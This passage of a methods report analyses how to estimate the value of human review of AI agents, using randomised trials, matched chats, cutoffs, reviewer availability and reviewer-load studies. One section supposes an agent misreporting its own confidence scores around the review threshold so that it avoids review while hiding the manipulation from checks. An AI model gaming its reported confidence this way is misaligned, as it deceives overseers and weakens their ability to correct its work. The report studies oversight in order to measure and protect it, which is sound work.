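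The chance of review can also differ between kinds of decision point. Qian and colleagues describe trials that treat people more often at rare, high-risk moments, so that the trial collects enough treated examples of them. This approach suits the agent's requests for review. In the refund example, the effect among requests is large enough to detect with about 175 requests at a 50% chance of review. The effect among the other refunds is much smaller, and detecting it at a 10% chance of review would take about 5,200 refunds.

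Withholding reviews also leads to more wrong refunds. If the operator granted half of 175 requests at random, it would refuse about 88 and could expect 18 more wrong refunds. Granting 80% would require collecting about 290 requests, but the operator would refuse only 58 and could expect 12 more wrong refunds.

All these figures treat decision points as independent. A run with ten decision points can be nearly as informative as ten short runs if review has little effect, but it is less informative if the same runs benefit from review at every step. In a long run, a single review may also change the final outcome by much less than 5 points, and halving the effect quadruples the required sample size.

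## Estimates from matched cases, thresholds and reviewer availability

Randomising review means refusing some requests, so many operators will want to estimate the effect of review from cases they already have. An ordinary log can provide an estimate if something other than the agent's judgement helped decide which cases a person saw, such as a fixed cutoff on a risk score or the number of reviewers available. Analysts also use matching, which pairs each case with a similar one that was treated differently. A field experiment on an agent serving real customers shows how much matching can establish.

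### Supervised agents at Alibaba

Wang and colleagues studied customer service at Taobao in August 2024, in an experiment with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an agent that handled standardised problems, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Standardised problems made up 5.8% of the chats.

The company randomised the workers, so comparing the two groups gives a sound estimate of what the agent and its supervisors achieved together. On standardised problems, chats became about 15% shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. Repeat contact about the same issue did not clearly change. The supervisors also gave more attention to the chats they still handled themselves, and the ratings of those chats rose by 0.09. These chats made up 94% of the total, so the overall average rating did not clearly change either.

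Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by whether and how a human stepped in. The monitoring program escalated 44.1% for technical reasons (problems beyond the agent's abilities) and 8.6% for emotional reasons (a frustrated or suspicious customer). Supervisors took over another 12.3% on their own initiative, and the agent finished the remaining 35.0% alone. They then matched each chat to one that a worker without the agent had handled from the start. They used twelve features, including the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past ratings, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message.

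| How a human stepped in | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor's own decision | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| Not at all | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |

All figures are differences from the matched human chats, and those for repeat contact are in percentage points. The paper gives the last change in duration as −64.6%, but that is the change in the logarithm of duration. The table converts all four duration changes to ordinary percentages.

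After a technical escalation, customers waited longer but rated the chat as highly as if a person had handled all of it. After an emotional escalation, every measure was worse. Repeat contact fell when supervisors stepped in on their own, but this could be due to chance, as could the small changes for technical escalations and for chats without escalation.

Wang and colleagues think timing explains much of this. Emotional escalations came late in the chat, when the customer was already upset, and the workers who took over made less effort. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and were less likely to take the initiative. Supervisors who stepped in unprompted did so earlier. But supervisors may also have chosen chats they could still save, and an upset customer may leave a worker with less to say. An operator could separate these explanations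 by randomly varying how sensitive the monitor is to signs of frustration.

### What the matched chats leave open

Alibaba randomised workers but did not randomise escalation. The researchers matched chats on features known at the start, so the matching doesn't account for frustration or changes of subject that arise later. Suppose 100 chats look identical at the start, but 10 of the customers will become angry and give a rating of 1 whoever serves them, while the other 90 will give a 4. Human-only chats with the same features would then average 3.7. If the monitor escalates the 10 angry customers, the matched comparison shows a loss of 2.7 points for escalated chats and a gain of 0.3 for the rest, although neither the agent nor the human takeover changed any rating.

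In this example the two errors cancel when we average over all 100 chats, and something similar may have happened at Taobao. Averaging the four rating differences in the table, weighted by number of chats, gives −0.45, close to the −0.41 from the randomised comparison. Matching therefore seems to recover the total effect on ratings reasonably well, but the two figures would agree even if matching divided that total wrongly among the four groups.

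The table also compares chats that the agent began and a human finished with chats that a human handled throughout. An operator wants to know the effect of review, which is the difference between a human taking over and the agent carrying on from the same point. If customers in technical escalations would have given the agent a 2 and a person a 3.5, a takeover that ends with a 3.5 adds 1.5 points, but the table shows a difference of about zero.

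Ratings fell by 0.86 in the chats that the agent finished alone and hardly at all after technical escalations, but this difference of 0.85 cannot be attributed to escalation alone. Payments were the subject of 73% of the chats that the agent finished alone, compared with 41% of the technical escalations. Matching each group to its own human chats adjusts for that recorded difference in subject, but it cannot show how the agent would have done if it had continued with a problem beyond its abilities.

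In all these chats, a program or a supervisor triggered the escalation, never the agent, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about whether agents choose the right moment to escalate.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

A monitor that escalates every case at or above a fixed score leaves no overlap in scores between reviewed and unreviewed cases, but cases just above and just below the cutoff are very similar. Suppose a program scores each refund for risk from 0 to 1 and sends every refund that scores at least 0.6 to a person. A refund that scores 0.601 gets reviewed and one that scores 0.599 does not, although they are almost equally risky. Regression discontinuity compares such cases to estimate the effect of review at the cutoff.

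If S is the score and k the cutoff, the estimate is

lim(s↓k) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑k) E[Y | S = s] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = k].

The left side is the average outcome as the score approaches the cutoff from above, minus the average as it approaches from below. The equation holds under the continuity assumption, which is that the average outcome with review and the average outcome without it both change smoothly at the cutoff. The log does not have to record the agent's doubt or the customer's tone, provided they are about the same just above and just below the cutoff.

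As an example, suppose the success rate is 0.95 − 0.5s without review and 0.90 − 0.2s with it, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Cases | Average score | Success without review | Success with review | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cutoff | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 |
| At the cutoff | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.78 | +0.13 |
| Above the cutoff | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.74 | +0.19 |

A raw comparison of reviewed and unreviewed cases gives 0.74 − 0.80 = −0.06. The jump at the cutoff gives the correct effect there, +0.13, but not the +0.19 for all reviewed cases or the +0.04 for the others, because far from the cutoff the log again has only one kind of outcome. An analyst could extend the two lines but could not check from the log whether the unseen parts were straight.

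The effect at the cutoff is still the right one for deciding whether to move the cutoff slightly. At $8 a review, a 13-point gain pays for itself on any refund above about $62, so this operator should probably lower the cutoff a little and estimate the effect again. Palomba and colleagues point out that if different batches of cases used different cutoffs, analysts can sometimes estimate effects between those cutoffs, given a further assumption about the shape of the curves. An operator free to vary the cutoff can set it at random for each case, which turns the design into a randomised trial over a range of scores.

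The method uses only cases near the cutoff, so it needs a large log. If 100 of 1,000 refunds fall close enough, with 50 on each side, the margin of error is about 0.18, which is larger than the effect. The $500 refund limit would be especially hard to study because subscription prices cluster at a few values. A log with many charges of $299 and $899 but few near $500 contains almost no cases to compare.

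### Tests on classifiers that defer to people

Palomba and colleagues tried this design on seven methods for deciding when a classifier should defer to a person. They used one artificial data set and four real ones: everyday pictures, galaxies, hate speech and chest X-rays. They estimated the effect at nine cutoffs, each leaving a different share of cases with the classifier.

On the artificial data, which had 50,000 cases, the combined system with the best method was most accurate when the classifier kept 40% of the cases. On cases at the cutoff, a person did 35.6 percentage points worse than the classifier when it kept 20% of the cases and 48.5 points better when it kept 60%. This difference changed sign near the point of highest accuracy, as expected, because there it no longer matters who takes the next case.

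On the real data, most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers tested each system on a fifth of the data, which left fewer than 900 X-rays, and they allowed for the hundreds of comparisons they made. One clear result came from the hate speech data, where one method passed the 10% of posts with the highest scores to people. At the cutoff, this raised accuracy by 34.8 points.

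No test can confirm the continuity assumption, but three checks can reveal a failure. An analyst can look for an unexpected pile of cases on one side of the cutoff, a jump in some feature that review could not have changed, or jumps in the outcome at false cutoffs where nothing happens. The galaxy data failed most of the tests for a pile of cases and showed jumps at false cutoffs. Most of its scores clustered around one value, so a tiny change in score meant a large change in accuracy. An agent that states its confidence only as 70%, 80% or 90% would cause similar problems.

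Palomba and colleagues also warn that people may try harder on cases they know a system has deferred. If an operator removed the "high risk" label from escalated refunds, the same reviewers might then achieve less.

### When the agent sets its own score

A noisy score does no harm if the log holds the exact number that the rule used. If the rule sends cases below 70% confidence to a person, the analyst can compare a case at 69% with cases at 71%, even if the agent would have given a different number a minute later. If nobody saved the number, the analyst has to ask the agent again, and the new answers scatter around the old ones. The share of cases reviewed then changes gradually across the 70% limit, so there is no jump to measure.

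An agent that can adjust its score is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent must ask for review when its confidence is below 70%, and its honest confidence is just below that limit in 100 cases and just above it in another 100. Half the cases in each group are sound, and the agent succeeds on 85% of these alone and 90% with review. The other half are shaky, and it succeeds on 45% of these alone and 66% with review. The true effect of review at the limit is therefore an average gain of 13 percentage points.

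Now the agent raises its stated confidence on the 50 sound cases below the limit, so that it can finish them itself. The 50 cases left for review succeed 66% of the time and the other 150 succeed 72% of the time, so review appears to do harm. A check for piled-up cases would detect this, because there are now three times as many cases above the limit as below it. But if the agent also lowers its confidence on the 50 shaky cases just above the limit, each side again has 100 cases, so the check finds nothing, and the estimate falls to −19 points.

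This can happen without the agent intending it. A model that has already decided to carry on may write a number that fits the decision. An operator can reduce the risk by computing the score outside the agent, for instance from the probabilities of its words, and by keeping the limit out of the agent's instructions. Requests that the agent makes freely have no score or limit, but if a separate program scores them and grants only those above a limit, the operator can estimate the effect of review for requests near that limit.

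### Running the unreviewed branch in a copy

Palomba and colleagues also made estimates using the classifier's own answers for the cases it deferred, so that both the human's and the classifier's outcomes were known. This method requires neither a cutoff nor unconfoundedness, and it covers every deferred case, not only those at the cutoff.

In the hate-speech example, people were 29.5 points more accurate than the classifier on the deferred posts. The system deferred only a tenth of the posts, so its overall accuracy rose by just 3 points, from 87.8% to 90.8%. An operator who saw only the overall gain might underrate how much the reviewers helped on the deferred posts. In the galaxy example, a person was right on 74% of the images and the classifier on 84%, so deferring every image would have made the system less accurate.

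Analysts can also calculate such effects for subgroups. When the system deferred a fifth of the X-rays, people improved accuracy by 26 points for male patients, while the gain for female patients was smaller and not clearly above zero. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helps men but not women. An operator would need to test whether the effects for men and women differ before acting on that difference.

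An operator can do the equivalent for an agent by saving its state before each review and later running the unreviewed branch in a copy of the environment. The copy needs the account data as they were when the state was saved, and tools that record a refund without paying it. In the refund example, rerunning the 300 escalated cases this way would show their success rate without review, and so give the correct effect of +0.202. Since the agent's choices vary at random, the operator should run each branch several times and average the results.

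The method works best for steps whose quality a program can check, such as a database query or the size of a refund. It is weaker when the rest of the run depends on people. A simulated customer has to replace the real one, and may be more patient or give clearer answers. Palomba and colleagues note that calling a model again may be expensive, have side effects or reveal sensitive data. With agents, for example, an email from the copied run could reach a real customer unless the operator blocks it.

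An operator can check the copy against cases that had no review, because their real outcomes are in the log. Suppose the agent succeeds in 93% of those cases when it reruns them in the copy, but succeeded in only 88% in reality. The copy then overstates the agent's success rate by 5 points. If it does the same for escalated cases, it makes review look 5 points less useful than it is. The error could be larger for escalated cases, since they may involve more argument with customers.

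Someone has to review a sample of the cases the agent settled alone to find out what review would have added, because rerunning the agent cannot show this. Reviewers can judge from the record whether a refund was correct, but they can no longer ask the customer for a receipt, and they may take less care when their answer won't affect the case.

### When reviewers are free

An agent may ask for help and proceed with a default action if nobody answers in time. Whether it gets a review then depends partly on how busy the reviewers are, which may be unrelated to the case. Statisticians call such an influence an instrument if it changes who gets the treatment, here the review, and affects the outcome only through that treatment.

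Suppose people review 20% of cases when the desk is busy and 50% when it is quiet, and that the success rate is 0.80 at busy times and 0.83 at quiet ones. With Z = 1 for a quiet desk, the effect of review is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]) = 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.10.

To see why, take 1,000 cases. Two hundred are reviewed whether the desk is busy or quiet, 500 are never reviewed, and 300 are reviewed only if the desk is quiet. Suppose 30 more decisions are correct when the desk is quiet than when it is busy. The other 700 cases are handled the same way in both conditions, so all 30 must come from the 300 whose review depends on availability. Review therefore raises the share of correct decisions in that group by 30/300, or 0.10. This estimate is useful for deciding whether to hire more reviewers, since a larger staff would review more of these cases.

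An instrument such as reviewer availability can remove the confounding even when the agent's doubt is missing from the log. In the refund example, suppose the desk answers every request when it is quiet and a random half when it is busy. Between quiet and busy periods, the share of hard refunds that get a review falls from 60% to 30%, and the success rate on hard refunds falls from 65% to 57.5%. Dividing the drop in success by the drop in reviews gives 0.075/0.30 = 0.25, which is the correct effect of review on the hard refunds for which the agent asks, whereas comparing reviewed and unreviewed hard refunds gave an estimate of zero.

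These calculations depend on three assumptions. First, the mix of cases must be the same at busy and quiet times, though a sale or a service failure could easily change it. Second, reviewer availability must affect outcomes only by changing whether a case is reviewed. Third, any case that would be reviewed when the desk is busy must also be one that would be reviewed when it is quiet. This third assumption could fail if reviewers pick the riskiest cases when they are busy but otherwise work in order of arrival.

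Waiting time can break the assumption that availability affects outcomes only through review. A rushed reviewer may make more mistakes, and a customer in a long queue may leave. Suppose 10 of the 30 extra correct decisions come from the 200 cases that always get a review, because reviewers have more time to think when they are less busy. Only 20 then come from the 300 cases, and the true effect is 0.067 instead of 0.10. An agent that can see the length of the queue could cause a similar error if it works more carefully when no help is available.

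An operator can test for this with cases whose treatment never changes. If refunds above $500 always go to a person, their success rate should differ between busy and quiet times only by chance. A larger difference would suggest that reviewers' haste, waiting or a change in the mix of cases is affecting the results. Refunds too small to ever be reviewed provide a second test, because reviewers' haste cannot affect them. Randomly choosing when extra reviewers work would keep the mix of cases from changing systematically with reviewer availability, but waiting could still affect the results.

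### Intensive-care beds as an example

Confounding by indication also affects studies of intensive care, because the sickest patients are the most likely to go there. Grieve, O'Neill and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Benefit of Intensive Care Unit Transfer for Deteriorating Ward Patients*, used the number of free beds as an instrument. They matched 4,596 pairs of similar British patients. In each pair, one patient was assessed when many beds were free (typically seven) and the other when few were (typically two). Doctors moved 43.4% of patients to intensive care when many beds were free and 33.1% when few were.

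In the raw data, patients who went to intensive care were 13.1 percentage points more likely to die within 28 days. Adjusting for recorded features reduced the difference to 7.4 points. With the instrument, intensive care appeared to lower the death rate by 4.9 points. We would expect the estimate to change direction like this if doctors respond to signs of illness that nobody records. But the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 26.4 points to an increase of 16.6, so the result does not rule out even the raw estimate.

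Harris, Singer and colleagues (2018), in *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care*, analysed data from the same study. The median wait for patients who entered intensive care was three hours when at least two beds were free and five hours when none were, and patients deteriorated more during the longer waits. Free beds therefore affect even patients who would enter intensive care anyway, and an estimate of the effect of transfer at any time assumes that they don't. Grieve and colleagues obtained similar results after excluding patients who moved more than 24 hours after assessment, but shorter delays remained in their data.

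Harris and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining the treatment as admission within four hours, so patients admitted later count as untreated. An operator could likewise study the effect of a review within ten minutes. They estimate that prompt admission lowers the 90-day death rate by 16.2 percentage points, with an interval from 1.1 to 31.3, among patients whom the assessor recommended for intensive care. Ordinary risk adjustment had shown no difference. They also found that bed shortages varied with the hour, the day and the season, and adjusted for this.

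The intervals are wide because the method divides a small difference in outcomes by a small difference in review rates, which magnifies the random error in the outcomes. With 1,000 busy-time cases and 1,000 quiet-time cases, the estimated effect of review is 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.11. Randomising review over the same 2,000 cases would give a margin of about 0.03. When availability changes the review rate by 30 percentage points, this method needs roughly eleven times as many cases as a randomised trial to reach the same precision.

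### Effects at the margin

When availability takes many values, an analyst can see how the value of review changes as reviewers take on more cases. The idea is to rank cases by their resistance to review, V, on a scale from 0 to 1. A case with a resistance of 0.3 gets a review whenever there are enough reviewers for more than 30% of cases. The marginal treatment effect is the average effect at one level of resistance:

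MTE(v) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | V = v].

Heckman and Vytlacil showed in 1999 how to use an instrument to estimate the effect of review at a given level of resistance, as *Treatment Effects with Multidimensional Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2022) recounts. If reviewer availability raises the review rate from 30% to 31%, only cases with resistance between 0.30 and 0.31 go from unreviewed to reviewed. Dividing the change in the success rate by 0.01 gives the average effect of review on those cases. *Identifying Effects of Multivalued Treatments* (2018) describes the estimate as the limit of a sequence of such ratios, which is the slope of a graph of the success rate against the review rate.

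Here is an invented example with four levels of staffing.

| Review rate | Success rate | Effect of the added reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.770 | |
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.030 / 0.15 = 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.830 | 0.030 / 0.30 = 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.836 | 0.006 / 0.30 = 0.02 |

The added reviews help less and less, so the cases most likely to get a review are also those that gain most from it. Economists expect this pattern when people choose a treatment for its benefits. *Marginal Interventional Effects* (2022) mentions the argument that people may decide whether to go to college based on what they expect to gain. For an agent, a falling gain from added reviews would be evidence that its requests and the review desk's choices together pick out cases where a person can help. A constant gain would suggest that they carry no information about how much a case benefits from review, and a rising gain would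 suggest that reviewers see the wrong cases first. The analyst can learn this without any record of how unsure the agent was.

The table also shows when more review stops being worth the cost. At $8 a review, an $80 refund needs a gain of 10 points to cover the cost. For refunds of that size, raising the review rate from 20% to 50% just breaks even, and raising it further to 80% loses money. An average effect over all cases could not show this. The analyst also could not calculate that average from the table, because the log doesn't show how the 5% of cases that are always reviewed would do without review, or how the 20% that are never reviewed would do with it.

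*Marginal Interventional Effects* notes that the ranking by resistance is equivalent to the usual assumptions about an instrument, including that more availability never causes a case to lose its review. With agents, the ranking may fail when several triggers compete for the same reviewers. For example, if supervisors use their free time to take over chats that interest them, some of the agent's requests may have to wait, and those cases then lose their reviews because availability increased.

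Grieve and colleagues used marginal effects to estimate who gains most from intensive care. They estimated that it lowered the death rate by 10.1 percentage points among patients who received it, and would have raised the rate by 3.3 points among those who stayed on the ward. This suggests that doctors choose well, but the intervals around both estimates are more than 35 points wide and include zero.

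### Forests with an instrument

Causal forests can use an instrument as well. In their work on generalized random forests, Athey and colleagues describe a version that estimates

τ(x) = Cov[Y, Z | X = x] / Cov[D, Z | X = x],

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. For a busy or quiet desk, this is the same ratio as before, calculated among cases with features x. The forest works like an ordinary causal forest, except that it looks for divisions that make this ratio differ, and that the analyst should subtract predictions from the instrument as well as from the outcome and the treatment.

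At each x, the result applies only to cases where review depends on whether a reviewer is available. Two kinds of refund could therefore have different estimates even if the average effect of review is the same for both, because availability determines review for different sorts of case within each kind.

Athey and colleagues used the method to estimate how a third child affects whether a mother works, from census data for 334,535 American mothers with at least two children. Parents with a boy and a girl are less likely to have a third child than parents of two boys or two girls, and the sexes of the children are effectively random. On average, a third child lowered the mother's chance of working by about 14 percentage points. In the forest's estimates, the effect seemed to come mainly from families where the father earned less. The researchers caution that the intervals were wide, and that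 the census measured the father's income after the birth, so the mother's choice could already have affected it.

The instrument in that study was weak because the sexes of the first two children changed the share of mothers with a third child by only about 6 percentage points. If reviewer availability changes the review rate by 30 points, roughly 15,000 refunds would provide as much information as the study's data. An operator with a log of that size can therefore expect intervals about as wide as the study's, and could use the forest to pick candidate kinds of refund for a randomised trial.

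## Whether estimates carry over when the agent does the asking

A randomised trial measures the effect of review on the cases in the trial. Most operators want to use the estimate later, in ordinary service, where the agent decides when to ask. Statisticians call this transporting an effect. The estimate carries over if a review has the same effect whether the agent requests it or the software imposes it, the analyst can adjust for a different mix of cases, the agent still asks about the same sort of case, and reviewers work as well as they did in the trial.

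### Requested and imposed reviews

When an agent asks for review, it pauses and usually writes a question. In a trial that imposes review, the software interrupts the agent, and the reviewer sees a proposed action without a question. Requested review may help more if the question points the reviewer to the right document, and less if it points to the wrong one. Statisticians call these two versions of a treatment. The effect of a requested review is

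Y(requested) − Y(0) = [Y(imposed) − Y(0)] + [Y(requested) − Y(imposed)].

The trial estimates only the average of the first bracket, so its estimate applies to requests only if the second bracket averages zero.

Help that an agent asks for can also arrive at a different time from help given at a set point. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 task descriptions with some information missing and had software supply it at set points in the run. On short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time if the goal arrived a tenth of the way through, 44% if it arrived halfway, and 40% if it never arrived. In a separate test on simulated office work, agents could ask for themselves. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway, while Gemini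 3 Flash never asked. An operator who lets agents decide when to ask, expecting the 38-point gain from early help, might get something closer to the 4-point gain from help halfway through.

On the office tasks, though, supplying the goal made no clear difference at any point, so the experiment doesn't show that asking late hurt the agents' performance there. The agents also could not ask questions in the runs with imposed help. Gulati and colleagues note that this may have changed how the agents planned, and treat the results of those runs as upper limits on the value of the information.

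Other evidence also suggests that requests may come late. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent that overlooks such evidence has no reason to ask for human review.

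Forcing an agent to ask did not improve its work in *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), where simulated users with different backgrounds gave agents the same web tasks in their own words. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, the average share of requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%. When the agent received the original instruction unchanged, the share on tasks that called for an action, such as sending an email, fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. The simulated user had answered with constraints that the instruction didn't contain. Since the test scored the agent against the original instruction, some of this drop may come from the agent doing what the user said.

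An operator can check whether the versions differ by randomly choosing whether the reviewer sees the agent's question. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 2,000 reviewed requests. The operator can test the pause in the same way, by delaying some imposed reviews for as long as a request usually waits. The operator can avoid the problem by randomising review after the agent has asked, because every review measured is then a response to a real request.

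### Adjusting for a different mix of cases

Suppose a trial gives the conditional effect τ(x) for each kind of case, and the agent asks about a case of that kind with probability r(x). If every request leads to review, the average effect among requests is

E[r(X) × τ(X)] / E[r(X)].

In the refund example, suppose the original agent is doubtful about exactly the hard refunds where the customer's story is inconsistent. The inconsistency is a feature of the case and doesn't depend on which agent handles it. The table applies the formula to three agents handling the same 1,000 refunds. Whichever agent asks, review adds 0.01 for easy refunds, 0.10 for hard ones with a consistent story and 0.30 for hard ones with an inconsistent story.

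| Agent | Requests: easy | Requests: hard, consistent | Requests: hard, inconsistent | Effect among requests | Prediction from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 60 | 180 | 0.202 | 0.162 |
| Asks about half of every kind | 300 | 100 | 100 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Asks mostly about routine refunds | 540 | 60 | 20 | 0.028 | 0.035 |

If an operator replaced the original agent with the one that asks about half the cases of every kind, the original estimate of a 0.202 gain per review would be more than twice the real gain.

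To apply the formula to a trial, the analyst gives each doubly robust score a weight and averages them:

Σ w(Xᵢ) × Γᵢ / Σ w(Xᵢ), where w(x) = (share of requests with features x) / (share of trial cases with features x).

If the trial had the same mix as the 1,000 refunds, inconsistent stories make up 20% of the trial and 60% of the original agent's requests, so each of those cases gets a weight of 3. Easy refunds get a weight of 1/3. Unequal weights reduce precision, so the 1,000 trial cases provide about as much information as 484 equally weighted ones.

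The features must include everything that changes the effect of review and is more or less common among the agent's requests than in the trial. The last column of the table shows what happens if the analyst knows only how hard each refund is. The trial's average of 0.20 for hard refunds is correct, but the original agent asks mostly about hard refunds that gain more than that from review. The trial must also contain every kind of case the agent asks about. If it left out refunds above $500, for example, reweighting the other refunds can't make up for the missing ones.

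Earlier reviews in a run can also change the mix of calls the agent reaches later. Sawarni and colleagues average over the calls that agents reached when every earlier call had an even chance of review. Suppose review adds 40 points to a cancellation if the agent has mistaken the customer's identity, and 5 points otherwise. If earlier reviews cut the share of mistaken identities from 20% to 10%, review adds an average of 8.5 points in the trial, but would add 12 in service without those earlier reviews.

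The number of requests per run also matters. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students decided when to practise, and the software then randomised what feedback they got. The main results average over all sessions, so students who practised often count for more. Likewise, a run in which an agent asks five times counts five times as much as a run in which it asks once. Before using an estimate, an operator should therefore compare the kinds of case and the number of requests per run with those in the trial.

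### When an update changes what a request means

Suppose a new version of the refund agent still requests review of 10% of easy refunds, but now requests it for 60% of hard ones whether or not the story is consistent. Per 1,000 refunds, it makes 60 easy and 240 hard requests, the same as the original, so a dashboard that counts requests by difficulty would show no change. But the effect among requests falls from 0.202 to 0.162, and the operator loses 12 correct decisions per 1,000 refunds. The old estimate of 0.25 for hard refunds that the agent asks about is now too high. The estimates for consistent and inconsistent stories are still right because they depend on the refund, not on whether the agent asks about it.

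Those estimates can also go out of date, since a better model leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct.

Models differ in when they ask, even within one family. A study by You and colleagues found large differences at similar levels of confidence. With no penalty for waiting, seven models asked for help on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least confident about, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth they were most confident about. Scale Labs reports that on programming tasks with three to five gaps each, GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.5 questions per task and Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7.

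Stated confidence can change as well. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their self-descriptions, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared ways, including the new model's confidence, to find the individual answers that got worse in five model updates, and found none that worked in general.

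An operator can check for such changes by giving both versions the same saved cases. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes the statistic

D = P(g_old(X) ≠ g_new(X)),

where g(X) is the type of outcome, such as answering or escalating. If an agent's choices vary at random, D needs a baseline. In the example, the two versions would make different choices about asking on 30% of refunds, but two runs of the original would already differ on 23%. Rerunning each version several times on each case is more informative. It would show that requests about inconsistent stories fell from 90% to 60% and requests about hard refunds with consistent stories rose from 30% to 60%. As *RADE* points out, the statistic cannot detect a change in content, such as a new version that asks about the same refunds but writes worse questions.

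### How load changes the value of a review

An agent that asks twice as often gives the same reviewers twice the work, so reviewing one refund can affect the outcome of another. Statisticians call this interference. Sawarni and colleagues assume there is none between runs, which is reasonable when the reviewer is a language model that can handle many calls at once, but not when it is a small team of people.

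Suppose a reviewer checks 30 refunds per shift and each review raises the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points, which gives 6 more correct decisions. With 60 refunds the reviewer has to rush, and each review adds only 12 points, which gives 7.2 more correct decisions. The extra 30 reviews therefore add 1.2 correct decisions, or 4 points each. A trial that randomised individual refunds within the busy shift would give an estimate of 12 points. At $8 a review, a 12-point gain covers the cost for refunds above about $67, but a 4-point gain covers it only for refunds above $200.

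In *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024) use queueing theory to model the effect of waiting. Their main example is a Kenyan programme in which staff contact tuberculosis patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. In the model, once there are enough patients to keep the staff busy, adding more patients lowers the average effect and can even make a trial less likely to detect it. They recommend that such trials report the service levels patients received. For a trial of human review, these would include the number of cases per reviewer and the waiting time.

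Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. Each agent can search for missing information, ask the person for it, or continue with other work. They prove that no score calculated from each task separately can always identify the best question to answer first. In one example, the person should answer an urgent question first if only one other task is waiting. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, the urgent question should wait, because its agent will probably find the answer alone and leave the person free for the third task. They also show that an agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, since the answer can arrive while it works. A request can therefore depend on how much other work the agent has, as well as on how unsure it is.

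In simulations of 864 sets of three or four tasks, the method of coordinating questions lowered costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. In the model, the person's answers are always correct, so it accounts for delay but not for hasty mistakes.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates those mistakes with a reviewer who makes no errors up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points per review, to a minimum of 20%. The test used 125 actions by coding agents, most of them dangerous enough to need approval. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was reviewed. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so the simulation shows that too much review could reduce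 safety but not how much review it would take.

### Measured changes in human review

Most of the measured evidence comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.

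The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But automated review spread from about 19% to 84% of changes over the same period and may have caught errors that people missed. Counting reversals also misses many defects. The study is good evidence that human review became shallower under load, but it can't show how much accuracy fell.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient overall. Habit and a growing backlog could explain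 the pattern, but so could improvements in the agents' code, which the researchers could not measure.

Differences between contributors complicate such comparisons. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, changes with signs of AI use were less likely to get human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the data by contributor removed the gap. Among contributors who submitted very large numbers of changes, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

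None of these studies assigned workloads at random or measured how many errors reviewers caught. An operator can measure the catch rate directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known errors into the review queue and counting how many reviewers catch under normal load. If they catch 90% of the errors at 30 cases per shift but 60% at 60 cases, an estimate from quiet shifts will not apply to busy ones. It also recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add staff.

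### Randomising whole shifts or reviewer pools

An operator can measure how extra load affects results by randomly assigning some shifts to send few cases to review and others to send many. The analyst then compares the outcomes of all cases in each shift, including those nobody reviewed. In the earlier example, the busy shifts would have 1.2 more correct decisions than the quiet ones, which gives the correct figure of 4 points for each extra review. Also randomising which refunds are reviewed within each shift would show that a review adds 20 points at low load and 12 at high load.

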